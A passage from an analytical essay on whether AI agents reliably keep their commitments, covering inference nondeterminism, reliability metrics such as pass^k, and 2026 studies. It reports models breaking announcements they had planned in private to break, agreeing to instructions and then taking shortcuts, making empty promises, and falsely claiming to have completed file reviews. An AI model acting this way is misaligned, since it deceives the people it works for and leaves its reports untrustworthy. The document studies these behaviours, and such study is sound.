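Berislav Marušić (2015) discusses the human version of this problem in *Evidence and Agency*. Someone who promises to give up smoking, or to stay married for life, may know that many people who make such promises fail. Believing they will succeed seems to ignore the evidence, but promising without believing it seems insincere. Marušić argues that people don't have to treat their own future choices as something to predict. When an action is up to them, they can decide to do it for good reasons and, on the basis of that decision, believe that they will. On this view, someone who offers the statistics instead is avoiding the decision.

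On this account, it matters where the agent's 10% risk comes from. If it comes from merchants' websites, the outcome isn't up to the agent, so the evidence should affect what it promises. It could say, "I will submit the form today, but there is about a one in ten chance that the website will reject it." If the risk is that the agent will lose interest halfway, Marušić's reasoning suggests that it should make up its mind and say "I will". The robot that promises to open the gate with probability 0.5, because it may later decide not to, is doing roughly what Marušić objects to. Durfee and Singh could reply that the robot has already made up its mind about what it will do in each case, and that the person waiting at the gate needs to know the odds.

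An unqualified "I will" can be honest even when outside events might prevent the action. Someone who says "I'll be there at six" doesn't need to mention that trains are sometimes late, because everyone knows it. But the subscription agent's owner may not know how often merchants' websites fail. If the agent does know and says only "I will cancel it", it may fully intend to cancel and still mislead the owner.

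Marušić's answer is hardest to apply when the risk comes from the way a language model samples its output. A person who notices their resolve weakening can renew it, but an agent that drops one task in ten because of random sampling may not be able to change that by deciding more firmly, since the decision is also sampled. It could add a reminder or a second check and rely on those when it promises. Without them, "I will submit the form" would be false about one time in ten, and the agent should tell the owner that failure rate.

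## Whether removing randomness makes an agent more trustworthy

If an agent drops one task in ten because of the way it samples its output, its developer could try to remove the randomness. An owner who had seen it keep a promise once could then expect it to keep the same promise again. Developers can remove much of the randomness, though this makes the agent slower. But the agent may then consistently do the wrong thing, and an agent at work rarely receives exactly the same input twice.

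### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one, which should remove all randomness.

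Commercial models still give varying answers at temperature 0. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish. The order can change the total because computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, but it gives 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

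*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation mainly to batching, not to the order in which calculations finish. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Producing text with a language model normally involves no step that depends on which calculation finishes first. In the paper's tests, the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row on a graphics chip.

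When two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

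Someone who knew exactly which requests the server was handling could in principle predict each of these answers. An owner doesn't know how many other people are using the model, so the variation looks random to the owner, just as the failures with telephone-only merchants did.

The tools and websites that an agent uses also change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a search service that returns an error halfway through a task, and a flight database that starts listing its fields in a new order and writing dates as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". A merchant might also move its cancellation button or offer a discount only on some days. Each change gives the agent a different input partway through its run, so its actions can vary even if its model is deterministic.

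### What deterministic inference achieves

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. Thinking Machines had put little work into making the deterministic version faster. The answers could still change if the company running the model switched to other chips or updated its software.

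A developer can make the arithmetic repeatable and still use sampling. Software usually makes its random draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed and input produce the same draws.

Repeatable runs are useful after a failure. If an agent fails to cancel a subscription, its developer can rerun it on the same input, reproduce the failure and test a fix. If a stochastic agent succeeds on the second run, the developer can't tell whether the fix worked or the agent succeeded by chance. An outside auditor could also rerun a disputed case. The developer and the auditor would both need a log of every web page and message the agent received, because the websites may have changed since.

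### Why repeatability is not enough

Removing randomness can make an agent keep fewer of its promises. Suppose an agent has promised to cancel when a renewal notice arrives, but for one merchant's notices the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to cancelling and 0.6 to merely filing the notice. With ordinary sampling, the agent cancels on 40% of runs. At temperature 0 it always takes the more probable action, so it never cancels. For a merchant where the probability of cancelling is 0.97, temperature 0 helps the owner by raising the rate of kept promises from 97% to 100%.

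Whether the average rises depends on the mix. If nine merchants in ten are of the 0.97 kind and the tenth is of the 0.4 kind, sampling gives an average keeping rate of

$$0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.4=0.913$$

At temperature 0, the average is 0.9, so the agent is slightly worse overall, but its failures are more predictable. Fixing the seed instead would leave the average roughly unchanged and would only determine in advance which inputs fail.

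A deterministic fault can also affect many people at once. If thousands of owners use the same agent and it can't handle a gym's new cancellation page, it will fail for every owner who wants to leave that gym. Random failures would affect only a few owners at a time. The developer might notice the shared fault sooner, but the gym may have charged all of them by then.

Removing randomness guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. An agent's input includes the date, the contents of the owner's inbox and the wording of the request. An owner who writes "cancel the gym" one month and "I'm done with the gym, please sort it out" another month has given the agent two different inputs, and a deterministic agent might always act on one and never on the other. If it cancels in response to four out of five equally common wordings, an owner who doesn't think about wording has an 80%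 chance of success, even though the agent contains no randomness.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for this weakness by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. Some models handled the rewording much better than others, but the newest were generally only modestly better than their predecessors. Most of the models did well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the tools' data, so an agent that can recover from a crashed service may still do worse when its instructions are reworded.

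### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that a single success rate leaves out most of what people need to know before depending on an agent. They propose 12 metrics in four groups, following the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the metrics cover | A failure in the subscription case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of the same task have the same result, use similar actions and cost about the same | The agent cancels on three runs out of five |
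| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | The agent cancels a "subscription" but not a "plan" |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent is sure that it cancelled, but the merchant never received the form |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows | The agent cancels the owner's health insurance by mistake |

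The revised version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though stronger models have since been released. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customer service, issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

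Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 except for the reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), where providers didn't allow it. Even so, every model often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. Sampling can't explain this for the models running at temperature 0. Batching and changes in the agent's surroundings remain possible causes, and small differences early in a long task can grow over the many steps that follow.

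Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks follow a more regular pattern. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of this variation is harmless, since agents tended to choose the same types of action and mainly changed their order. The cost of a run also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

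Safety improved more clearly. The latest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake that matters most to someone whose agent handles payments.

*Key Findings*, the summary page of Princeton's public leaderboard for these tests, reports the same slow progress and adds that reliability depends heavily on the type of task. An agent that is reliable at open-ended research may do badly at structured customer service, and the reverse also happens. So an owner can't assume that an agent with a good score on GAIA will cancel subscriptions reliably. The researchers also tested each model with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, so the same model could behave differently inside a commercial product.

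Errors in grading add to the uncertainty. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two leaderboards, one of them HAL, the Princeton project that includes the reliability leaderboard. On one set of airline tasks, a general-purpose agent seemed to trail a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that never started the grader, so the leaderboard recorded about half of its runs as failures without grading them. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

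Grading errors distort measures of consistency more than measures of accuracy. If a grader wrongly fails a random 2% of a perfect agent's runs, the agent will appear to succeed 98% of the time but to have only about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of passing five runs in a row.

### Confidence as a substitute for consistency

An inconsistent agent would be much less trouble if it could tell its owner which jobs had gone wrong. To study whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each one to rate its confidence after it finished a task. They measured calibration, which is how well the ratings match the results overall. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. They also measured discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate the successes from the failures.

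An agent can be well calibrated but poor at telling its failures from its successes, or the reverse. If the subscription agent reports 97% confidence after every one of its 100 jobs, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the owner find the three failures. Another agent might report 70% after each of its 97 successes and 60% after each of its three failures. It is badly calibrated, but an owner who learns to check every job rated below 65% will find all three failures with three checks.

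Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did especially well on both benchmarks. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it has barely changed, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Current agents are therefore becoming better at estimating how often they succeed without reliably becoming better at recognising the particular occasions when they don't. (Bad answer keys can make calibration look worse than it is. An agent that is rightly confident appears overconfident if the key marks its correct answer as wrong, and calibration scores rose when the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks.)

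The ratings came after the work was done, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than what to promise. An agent that says "I will cancel with a probability of at least 0.95" needs an estimate before it starts, when it hasn't yet seen whether the merchant's website works.

### Success on every run

Someone who needs an agent to succeed repeatedly can use a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If a task has success rate p and its runs are independent, the chance is p to the power k. For a benchmark with N tasks, whose success rates are p₁ to p_N, the score is the average:

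$$\text{pass}^k=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_t^{\,k}$$

It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

Two agents can both succeed on half of all runs in different ways. A fixed agent always passes the same half of its tasks and never passes the rest. A coin-toss agent has a 50% chance of passing each task on every run. For the fixed agent, half of the terms in the first formula are 1 and half are 0, whatever k is, so pass^k stays at 0.5. For the coin-toss agent, pass^k is 0.5 to the power k.

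| Number of runs, k | Fixed agent: all succeed | Coin-toss agent: all succeed | Fixed agent: at least one succeeds | Coin-toss agent: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.25% | 50% | 93.75% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |

A single-run benchmark would rank these agents as equals. Real agents fall somewhere between them, and for two runs we can express their position exactly. Let a be an agent's average success rate, and let C measure its consistency on a scale from 0 (every task has the same success rate) to 1 (each task either always succeeds or always fails). If C is the variance of the success rates between tasks divided by a(1 − a), the largest value that variance can take, then

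$$\text{pass}^2=a^2+C\,a(1-a)$$

An agent with an average success rate of 90% therefore has a pass^2 between 81% and 90%, depending on its consistency. The outcome-consistency metric in the Princeton tests similarly compares how much results vary between runs to the most they could vary at the agent's level of accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, applies pass^k to questions that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on repeated attempts. The questions involve no tools or websites, so any inconsistency comes from the model and the system running it.

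Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistency across attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to about 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five scored 100% when they had to succeed at least once in four attempts, so they could solve every family of questions but not consistently.

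The best models' errors must have clustered in a small share of the questions, though. If passing a family takes four correct answers to each of its four questions, a model with an independent 97% chance on every answer would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families, and the best models did much better. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in reading images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports the main types of mistake, with 31% of wrong answers involving a misjudged position, direction or path and 23% involving miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with text. Someone who knows this can double-check answers about pictures and leave most of the others alone.

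Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore contains far more troublesome questions than an ordinary user would ask, so the 86% doesn't estimate how models do on everyday questions.

### Which agent a principal should prefer

For one unfamiliar task with no chance to check or retry, the fixed agent and the coin-toss agent each have a 50% chance of success. The choice between them depends on what the principal can do before or after a failure.

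The coin-toss agent is better if failures show up at once and trying again is safe. It has an almost 94% chance of succeeding within four attempts and needs two on average, while repeating a task doesn't help the fixed agent. The coin-toss agent suits a programmer whose tests immediately reveal whether its code works, or a cancellation form if the merchant sends a confirmation and ignores duplicates. It is a poor choice for bank transfers, because if it wrongly thinks a payment has failed and retries, it will pay twice.

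The fixed agent is better if the same tasks recur. Suppose an owner has 20 jobs to be done every month. With the fixed agent, the owner checks all 20 in January, finds ten failures and does those ten jobs by hand from February, for a total of ten failures and 20 checks that year. With the coin-toss agent, the owner can expect about 120 failures in the year's 240 jobs, and must check all 240 to be sure of catching them. That agent has about a one in 4,000 chance of completing any particular job successfully in all 12 months.

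Rabanser and colleagues also prefer agents that fail on the same tasks each time. They call an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks "far more manageable" than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. They add that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it works alone.

For most commitments, an owner should probably prefer an agent that always fails the same tasks to one that fails at random, provided they can find out which tasks it fails. A promise usually has a deadline, and the first sign of a broken one may be a charge on the owner's card, when it is too late for a random agent to try again. Finding out which tasks the agent fails is hard, though. If its failures depend on a detail the owner never notices, such as whether the request contains the word "plan", they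 will look random to the owner. Rewording the request may then work where repeating it would not.

An agent can also be consistent without serving its user's interests. The agent whose developer takes commissions cancels every cheap subscription and never cancels an expensive one, so it is a fixed agent, and its pass^k would be the same for every k. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals that conflict with its user's. The owner of a perfectly repeatable agent still has to ask why it fails on some tasks and not others.

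## Whether agents break commitments by chance or by circumstance

An owner who finds that an agent broke three of a hundred promises will want to know what the three had in common. They may be unrelated, in which case the next failure could come anywhere. But if all three involved telephone-only merchants, the agent's failures are selective, meaning they happen in circumstances someone could identify in advance. Its 97% average is then too high for those merchants and too low for the others.

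A little arithmetic separates the two cases. Let a be the agent's overall keeping rate and p_c its keeping rate in circumstance c. If we score each promise 1 when the agent keeps it and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

$$a(1-a)=\underbrace{\text{variance of }p_c}_{\text{circumstance}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }p_c(1-p_c)}_{\text{chance}}$$

The first part shows how much the keeping rate differs between circumstances. The second shows how much the results still vary when the circumstance stays the same. For the subscription agent the total is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 in both cases. If the telephone merchants explain everything, all of it belongs to the first part, and if the failures fall evenly at random, all of it belongs to the second. (The first part's share of the total is the same consistency measure, C, that separates a fixed agent from a coin-toss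 agent, with circumstances in place of tasks.)

To tell how many broken commitments are due to chance and how many to circumstance, researchers have to put the agent in the same circumstances more than once. In 2026 several groups measured how often language models do what they have said or been asked to do. The rates differed greatly between circumstances, but only some of the experiments repeated the same circumstances.

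### Announcements in games

Games are useful for studying promises because researchers know exactly what a player gains by breaking one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six games in groups of three to five. In one game, Public Goods, each player starts with five tokens and puts some, all or none of them into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. Each model saw its own public announcement and those of the other players in the prompt, then made its actual choice. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements.

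The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models make their own, so that every model would face the same temptations. They also told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout, so a model that ignored its announcement may only have been following instructions.

The results suggest that at least one model ignored its own announcements. If each possible announcement comes up equally often, a player that ignores its own will break it 50% of the time in a game with two options and 83% of the time in a game with six, matching it otherwise by chance. GPT-5-mini had exactly these rates in all three two-option games and all three six-option games, whatever the size of the group. It would probably have had the same average of 66.7% if the prompt had never mentioned an announcement, so that average is weak evidence of a tendency to deceive.

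A player that chose its moves by rolling a die would also break 50% and 83% of its announcements. The rate alone doesn't show whether a player's choices depend entirely on the situation or are pure chance. Shi and colleagues put every situation to every model five times at temperature 1, and these repeated answers make it possible to tell the two apart.

| Model | Announcements broken | Situations with the same answer all five times | Average share of answers matching the most common one |
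|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 85.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 66.9% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 45.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 22.2% | 69.1% |

An agent choosing at random would give the same answer all five times in fewer than 1% of situations, so circumstance explains most of GPT-5-mini's choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 broke their announcements about equally often, but Claude almost always made the same choice in the same situation, while DeepSeek changed its answer at least once in more than half of the situations. Someone who knew the situation could therefore predict Claude's choices much better than DeepSeek's.

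The figures probably understate how consistent the models were about keeping or breaking their word, because they measure agreement on the action, and in a six-option game two different actions can both break the same announcement. The exact levels are also uncertain, because a second table, arranged by game, gives average agreement of between 91% and 96%, which is too high to fit the figures for the individual models.

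The 56.6% figure doesn't show this variation, because the researchers took the most common of the five answers as the model's decision. Voting pushes rates towards 0% or 100%. In a two-option game, a model that breaks an announcement on 60% of runs will break it in about 68% of five-run votes, and a model that breaks it on 90% of runs will break it in more than 99% of votes. Voting therefore makes failures look more selective than they are. Qwen3-30B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, seems extremely selective in groups of three, where it kept every announcement in Public Goods and broke every one in El Farol (a game about a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the players go). But it was also the least consistent of the nine models from run to run, so some of those 0% and 100% rates may come from divided votes.

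### Promises the models made themselves

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Five copies of a model played each of the six games together 20 times, starting afresh each time and playing for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action.

No model was honest in every game or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. It broke 61.9% of them in Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone suffers unless one player makes a sacrifice. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, went from breaking 10.2% in a game about sharing a fishing lake to 98.6% in El Farol, and GPT-5.2 went from 15.3% to 96.7%. An owner who had watched Claude play only Weakest Link, where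 it kept a thousand announcements, would have had no warning that it would break most of those it made in Volunteer's Dilemma.

How often the agents broke their announcements depended on the round as well as the game. In Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of this game, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke more announcements as the game went on, rising from 10% at the start to more than 30% by the fifth round. An average over ten rounds would therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in either the first round or the last.

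In the games where models broke the most announcements, they had already written the breach into their private plans more than 90% of the time. Anyone able to read the plans could have predicted nearly all of these breaches, though they might have looked like bad luck to the other players. GPT-5.2 was a clear exception in Volunteer's Dilemma. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaches there, so it usually changed course after hearing what the others had announced.

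These plans are limited evidence, because a model's written plan may not reflect the process that produces its choice. The prompt also asked separately what the model intended to do and what it would tell the others, which hints that the answers may differ. Before the final choice, the model saw its plan again, along with an instruction to maximise its outcome. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. In their one-shot games, by contrast, most of the models' explanations for broken announcements showed little or no awareness that a promise was involved. The two findings are compatible, because the announcements in those games were written for the models, which therefore had less reason to mention them.

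Broken announcements didn't always hurt anyone. In Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned an average of 2.99 points per player, close to the 3 they would earn if everyone always ordered the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many, but it ordered the expensive dish, and its groups earned only 2 points per player.

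Better promise-keeping did not always mean better behaviour. In games that mixed Claude and GPT players, both kinds began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their announcements had become completely reliable without any change in what they ordered. Hawley's account allows this route to trustworthiness, in which an agent improves its record by promising less.

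### One average for two kinds of instruction

Most owners give their agents work rather than games, sometimes with instructions about how to do it, and an agent that agrees to those instructions has made a promise. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files by opening each one individually, when a tool for reading many files at once was also available. When the request was plainly worded, no model complied in any of 60 sessions, although they said they would in at least 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open the files individually in all ten of its sessions, then took the shortcut each time.

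The same models nearly always complied when asked to record their reasons, and their compliance with three other instructions fell somewhere in between.

| Instruction | Average compliance | Least compliant model | Most compliant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% | 88% | 100% |
| Read a file, report on it, then open the next | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| Read three sources separately before comparing them | 20% | 0% | 100% |
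| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| Open each file individually | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a company gives such an agent 20 jobs that require recorded reasons and 20 that require masked data. Its pooled compliance rate will be about

$$\frac{20\times0.97+20\times0.04}{40}=0.505$$

or roughly 50%. That figure is a correct average and a bad guide to every one of the 40 jobs. A manager who relied on it would expect about ten of the masking jobs to go as instructed, when in fact the agent will probably do one or none of them properly. The same manager would think it practically impossible for the agent to record its reasons on all 20 of the other jobs, because a 50.5% agent would manage that about once in a million attempts. With a true rate of 97%, the chance is about 54%.

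In this case, pooling the two rates makes the agent look useless, although it is easy to use well. Once the company knows each rate, it can leave the decision log to the agent and assign the data masking to a person or a simple program.

Shin also tested whether chance could explain the failures. If unlucky draws had caused them, changing the amount of randomness in the sampling should have changed the results. But the models used the shortcut in all 45 sessions, at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Changes in circumstances had large effects. Mentioning a deadline raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance with the file-reading instruction from 0% to 100%. Forbidding batch reading did the same for Claude but had no effect on GPT-4o, which responded better to a request made "as a senior auditor" (62% compliance). Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, and a single message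 correcting the model got it to comply in 30 out of 30 sessions.

When we apply the variance formula to the five rates for each model, the type of instruction accounts for about 91% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4's results and about 65% in GPT-4o's, with the other four models in between. The remaining variation is an upper limit on how much is due to chance. For example, GPT-4o complied with the read-and-report instruction half the time, which could mean that it complied at random, or that it always complied in some settings and never in others. Dividing the circumstances more finely can increase the share of variation they explain but can't reduce it.

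Shin attributes models' following some instructions and not others to training that rewards text people like. Recording reasons makes an answer look more thorough, while opening files one at a time doesn't show in the answer. This fits the pattern, and the masking task rules out the simpler explanation that models were drawn to a batch tool, because that task didn't offer one. But the experiments didn't vary how the models were rewarded in training, so they can't confirm Shin's explanation. They also cover only five kinds of instruction, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are well behind current ones.

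### Missing tools and lapses of memory

An agent may fail selectively because it lacks the means to do what it says, even when nothing tempts it to break its word. Tang and colleagues measured how often this happens by sending 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent, to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies failed. The model made an empty promise in 37.2% of all replies and claimed to have done something it had not done in 8.7%. The program that checked the replies was sometimes too strict, but the researchers put the failure rate at 31.5% or more even after resolving every doubt in the models' favor.

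The failure rate depended on which tools the models had and what they were asked to do. It fell to 14.8% when they had a scheduler, 23.7% when they could open a ticket for a human team, and 28.8% when they had a memory store. Without tools, the models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something for next time but on only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. Telling them plainly what they could not do between messages cut the overall rate from 45.9% to 25.0%, but similar information did not change the rate when they had a scheduler.

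GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed on only 4.4% of the requests it received without tools, though this figure may be too low because the model judged its own replies. It usually said that it couldn't do the job or asked a question. Empty promises therefore seem to be mainly a problem of small models, though many cheap products run on them. Tang and colleagues sent each request only once in each configuration, so their main results can't show whether a model that made an empty promise would make it again if it received the same request.

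An agent with the right tools can still forget. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulated a week in which agents had to carry out 81 delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening, while doing other things. It tested eight models in eight set-ups. Averaged over the models, the best set-up for each kind of task led to agents completing only 50.0% of tasks they had heard about on an earlier day and 47.2% of tasks whose details had changed. In set-ups with a single agent, the best results were 60.4% on tasks that required checking a clock and 15.8% on those that required checking another source, such as email.

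Frequent automatic reminders helped with the last two kinds, but they also made the agents act when nothing was due. Across the eight models, false alarms rose from 199 without reminders to 489 with a reminder every half hour. An owner who used reminders to fix an agent's missed cancellations could easily find that it had started cancelling things it should have left alone.

The tasks in this simulation were the user's plans, not promises the agent had made. Each model went through the week only once per set-up, so although some tasks are clearly harder than others, the results can't show whether an agent would miss the same ones again. The agents may well have had the information they needed. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models could retrieve facts almost perfectly from about 100,000 tokens of text when asked, but their ability to act on those facts unprompted fell sharply. Asking an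 agent whether it remembers a promise is therefore a weak test of whether it will keep it.

### A baseline for forgetting

In their study of who may release a promise, Wei and colleagues ran 1,440 scripted conversations in a simulated office. In each one, the agent promised to do something for a colleague once a condition held. Somebody then tried to cancel the promise in most of the conversations. In the rest, nobody did, and these show how often an agent drops a promise for no apparent reason. Most of the other experiments lack this comparison.

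The other results need to be compared with a baseline in which nobody says anything to the model about its promises. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 61% of its promises after someone with no right to cancel them spoke up, but it also dropped 64% in the baseline. The interruption made no difference, so the model was mostly forgetting rather than being too obedient. Qwen3.8-27B dropped 31% of its promises in the baseline and 89% after a colleague directly told it not to bother. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 17% and 83%. Those two models were responding to the colleague's instruction, and a paragraph of policy explaining who may cancel a request largely stopped them from doing so.

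Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 69% of promises after the person it had promised told it not to, often a few messages after acknowledging the cancellation. The policy didn't help much, but having the model record the status of each promise in a ledger cut the rate from 67% to 6% for promises cancelled by that person or their delegate. Since keeping a record helped much more than the policy did, the model had probably lost track of the cancellations.

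Even the baseline forgetting, which appeared random, depended partly on the kind of promise and the length of the wait. One of the six kinds of promise used in the main results was to post an announcement, but the badly written request left out the text. GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models asked for the text instead of posting. An agent that missed every promise of that kind and kept all the others would drop one in six, or 17%, which is GPT-6.1 Sol's figure. In conversations where somebody brought up the promise, Llama's odds of dropping it were about 15 times higher when 20 messages, rather than one, came between that reminder and the time to act.

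The researchers used synthetic conversations and ran most of them only once per model. They could therefore measure how much each circumstance raised the rate of dropped promises, but not how much of the remaining variation was due to chance.

### When the agent writes the record

An owner can find a pattern in an agent's failures only by knowing which commitments it broke, and the agent's own reports are a poor source of that information. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's capacity, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In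 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its final report to have done a complete review or didn't mention that it had left files unopened.

If an owner assumed a review was complete whenever the agent admitted no gap, they would count 87% of runs as complete, when the true figure was 32%. The agents that admitted a gap would look worst, although they were the only ones that reported incomplete work honestly. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the faults that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

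This experiment comes closest to the design the question needs, because almost every model attempted every job 20 times. (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five.) The results varied strongly from job to job and also between runs of the same model on the same job, so both circumstance and chance affected them. Even knowing the job, an owner could not have predicted whether a given run would end in a complete review, an honest admission or a false claim.

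In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the agent to delegate parts of the review to copies of itself. Delegation made the reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports failed to disclose it, depending on the model. More capable models were no more candid about incomplete work than weaker ones from the same company. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs through trial runs on a Claude model. The rates are therefore probably higher than an owner would see on routine work.

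Reading the reports carefully wouldn't have solved the problem. Shin asked nine people to judge from a model's text alone whether it had followed its instructions. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had. Judgments based on the log of files opened were far more accurate.

### An experiment that would separate the two

These studies leave little doubt that language models break commitments selectively. The same model can keep nearly all its promises in one setting and almost none in another, and changing a tool, a sentence in the prompt or a partner in a game can shift the rate by tens of percentage points. The role of chance is much less clear. The models' repeated answers suggest that chance played very little part in Claude Sonnet 4.5's games but a large part in Qwen3-30B's.

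An agent's failures can follow a pattern because of a payoff, a missing tool, a long delay or an ambiguous request. Only the payoff resembles a motive, so selective failure isn't in itself evidence of disloyalty. Someone who thinks trust depends on an agent's values would want an experiment that varies these causes one at a time.

To test a subscription agent, researchers could simulate merchants, check that the agent's tools allow it to keep each promise, and then have it make the promise in its own words. Some subscriptions would be cheap and others expensive. For half of each kind, the agent's instructions would mention that the merchant pays the agent's developer a commission, which gives four circumstances. The prompt wouldn't tell the agent to maximise anything. The researchers would run each circumstance 50 times from exactly the same input, score every run separately, and take the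 result from the merchant's database instead of the agent's report.

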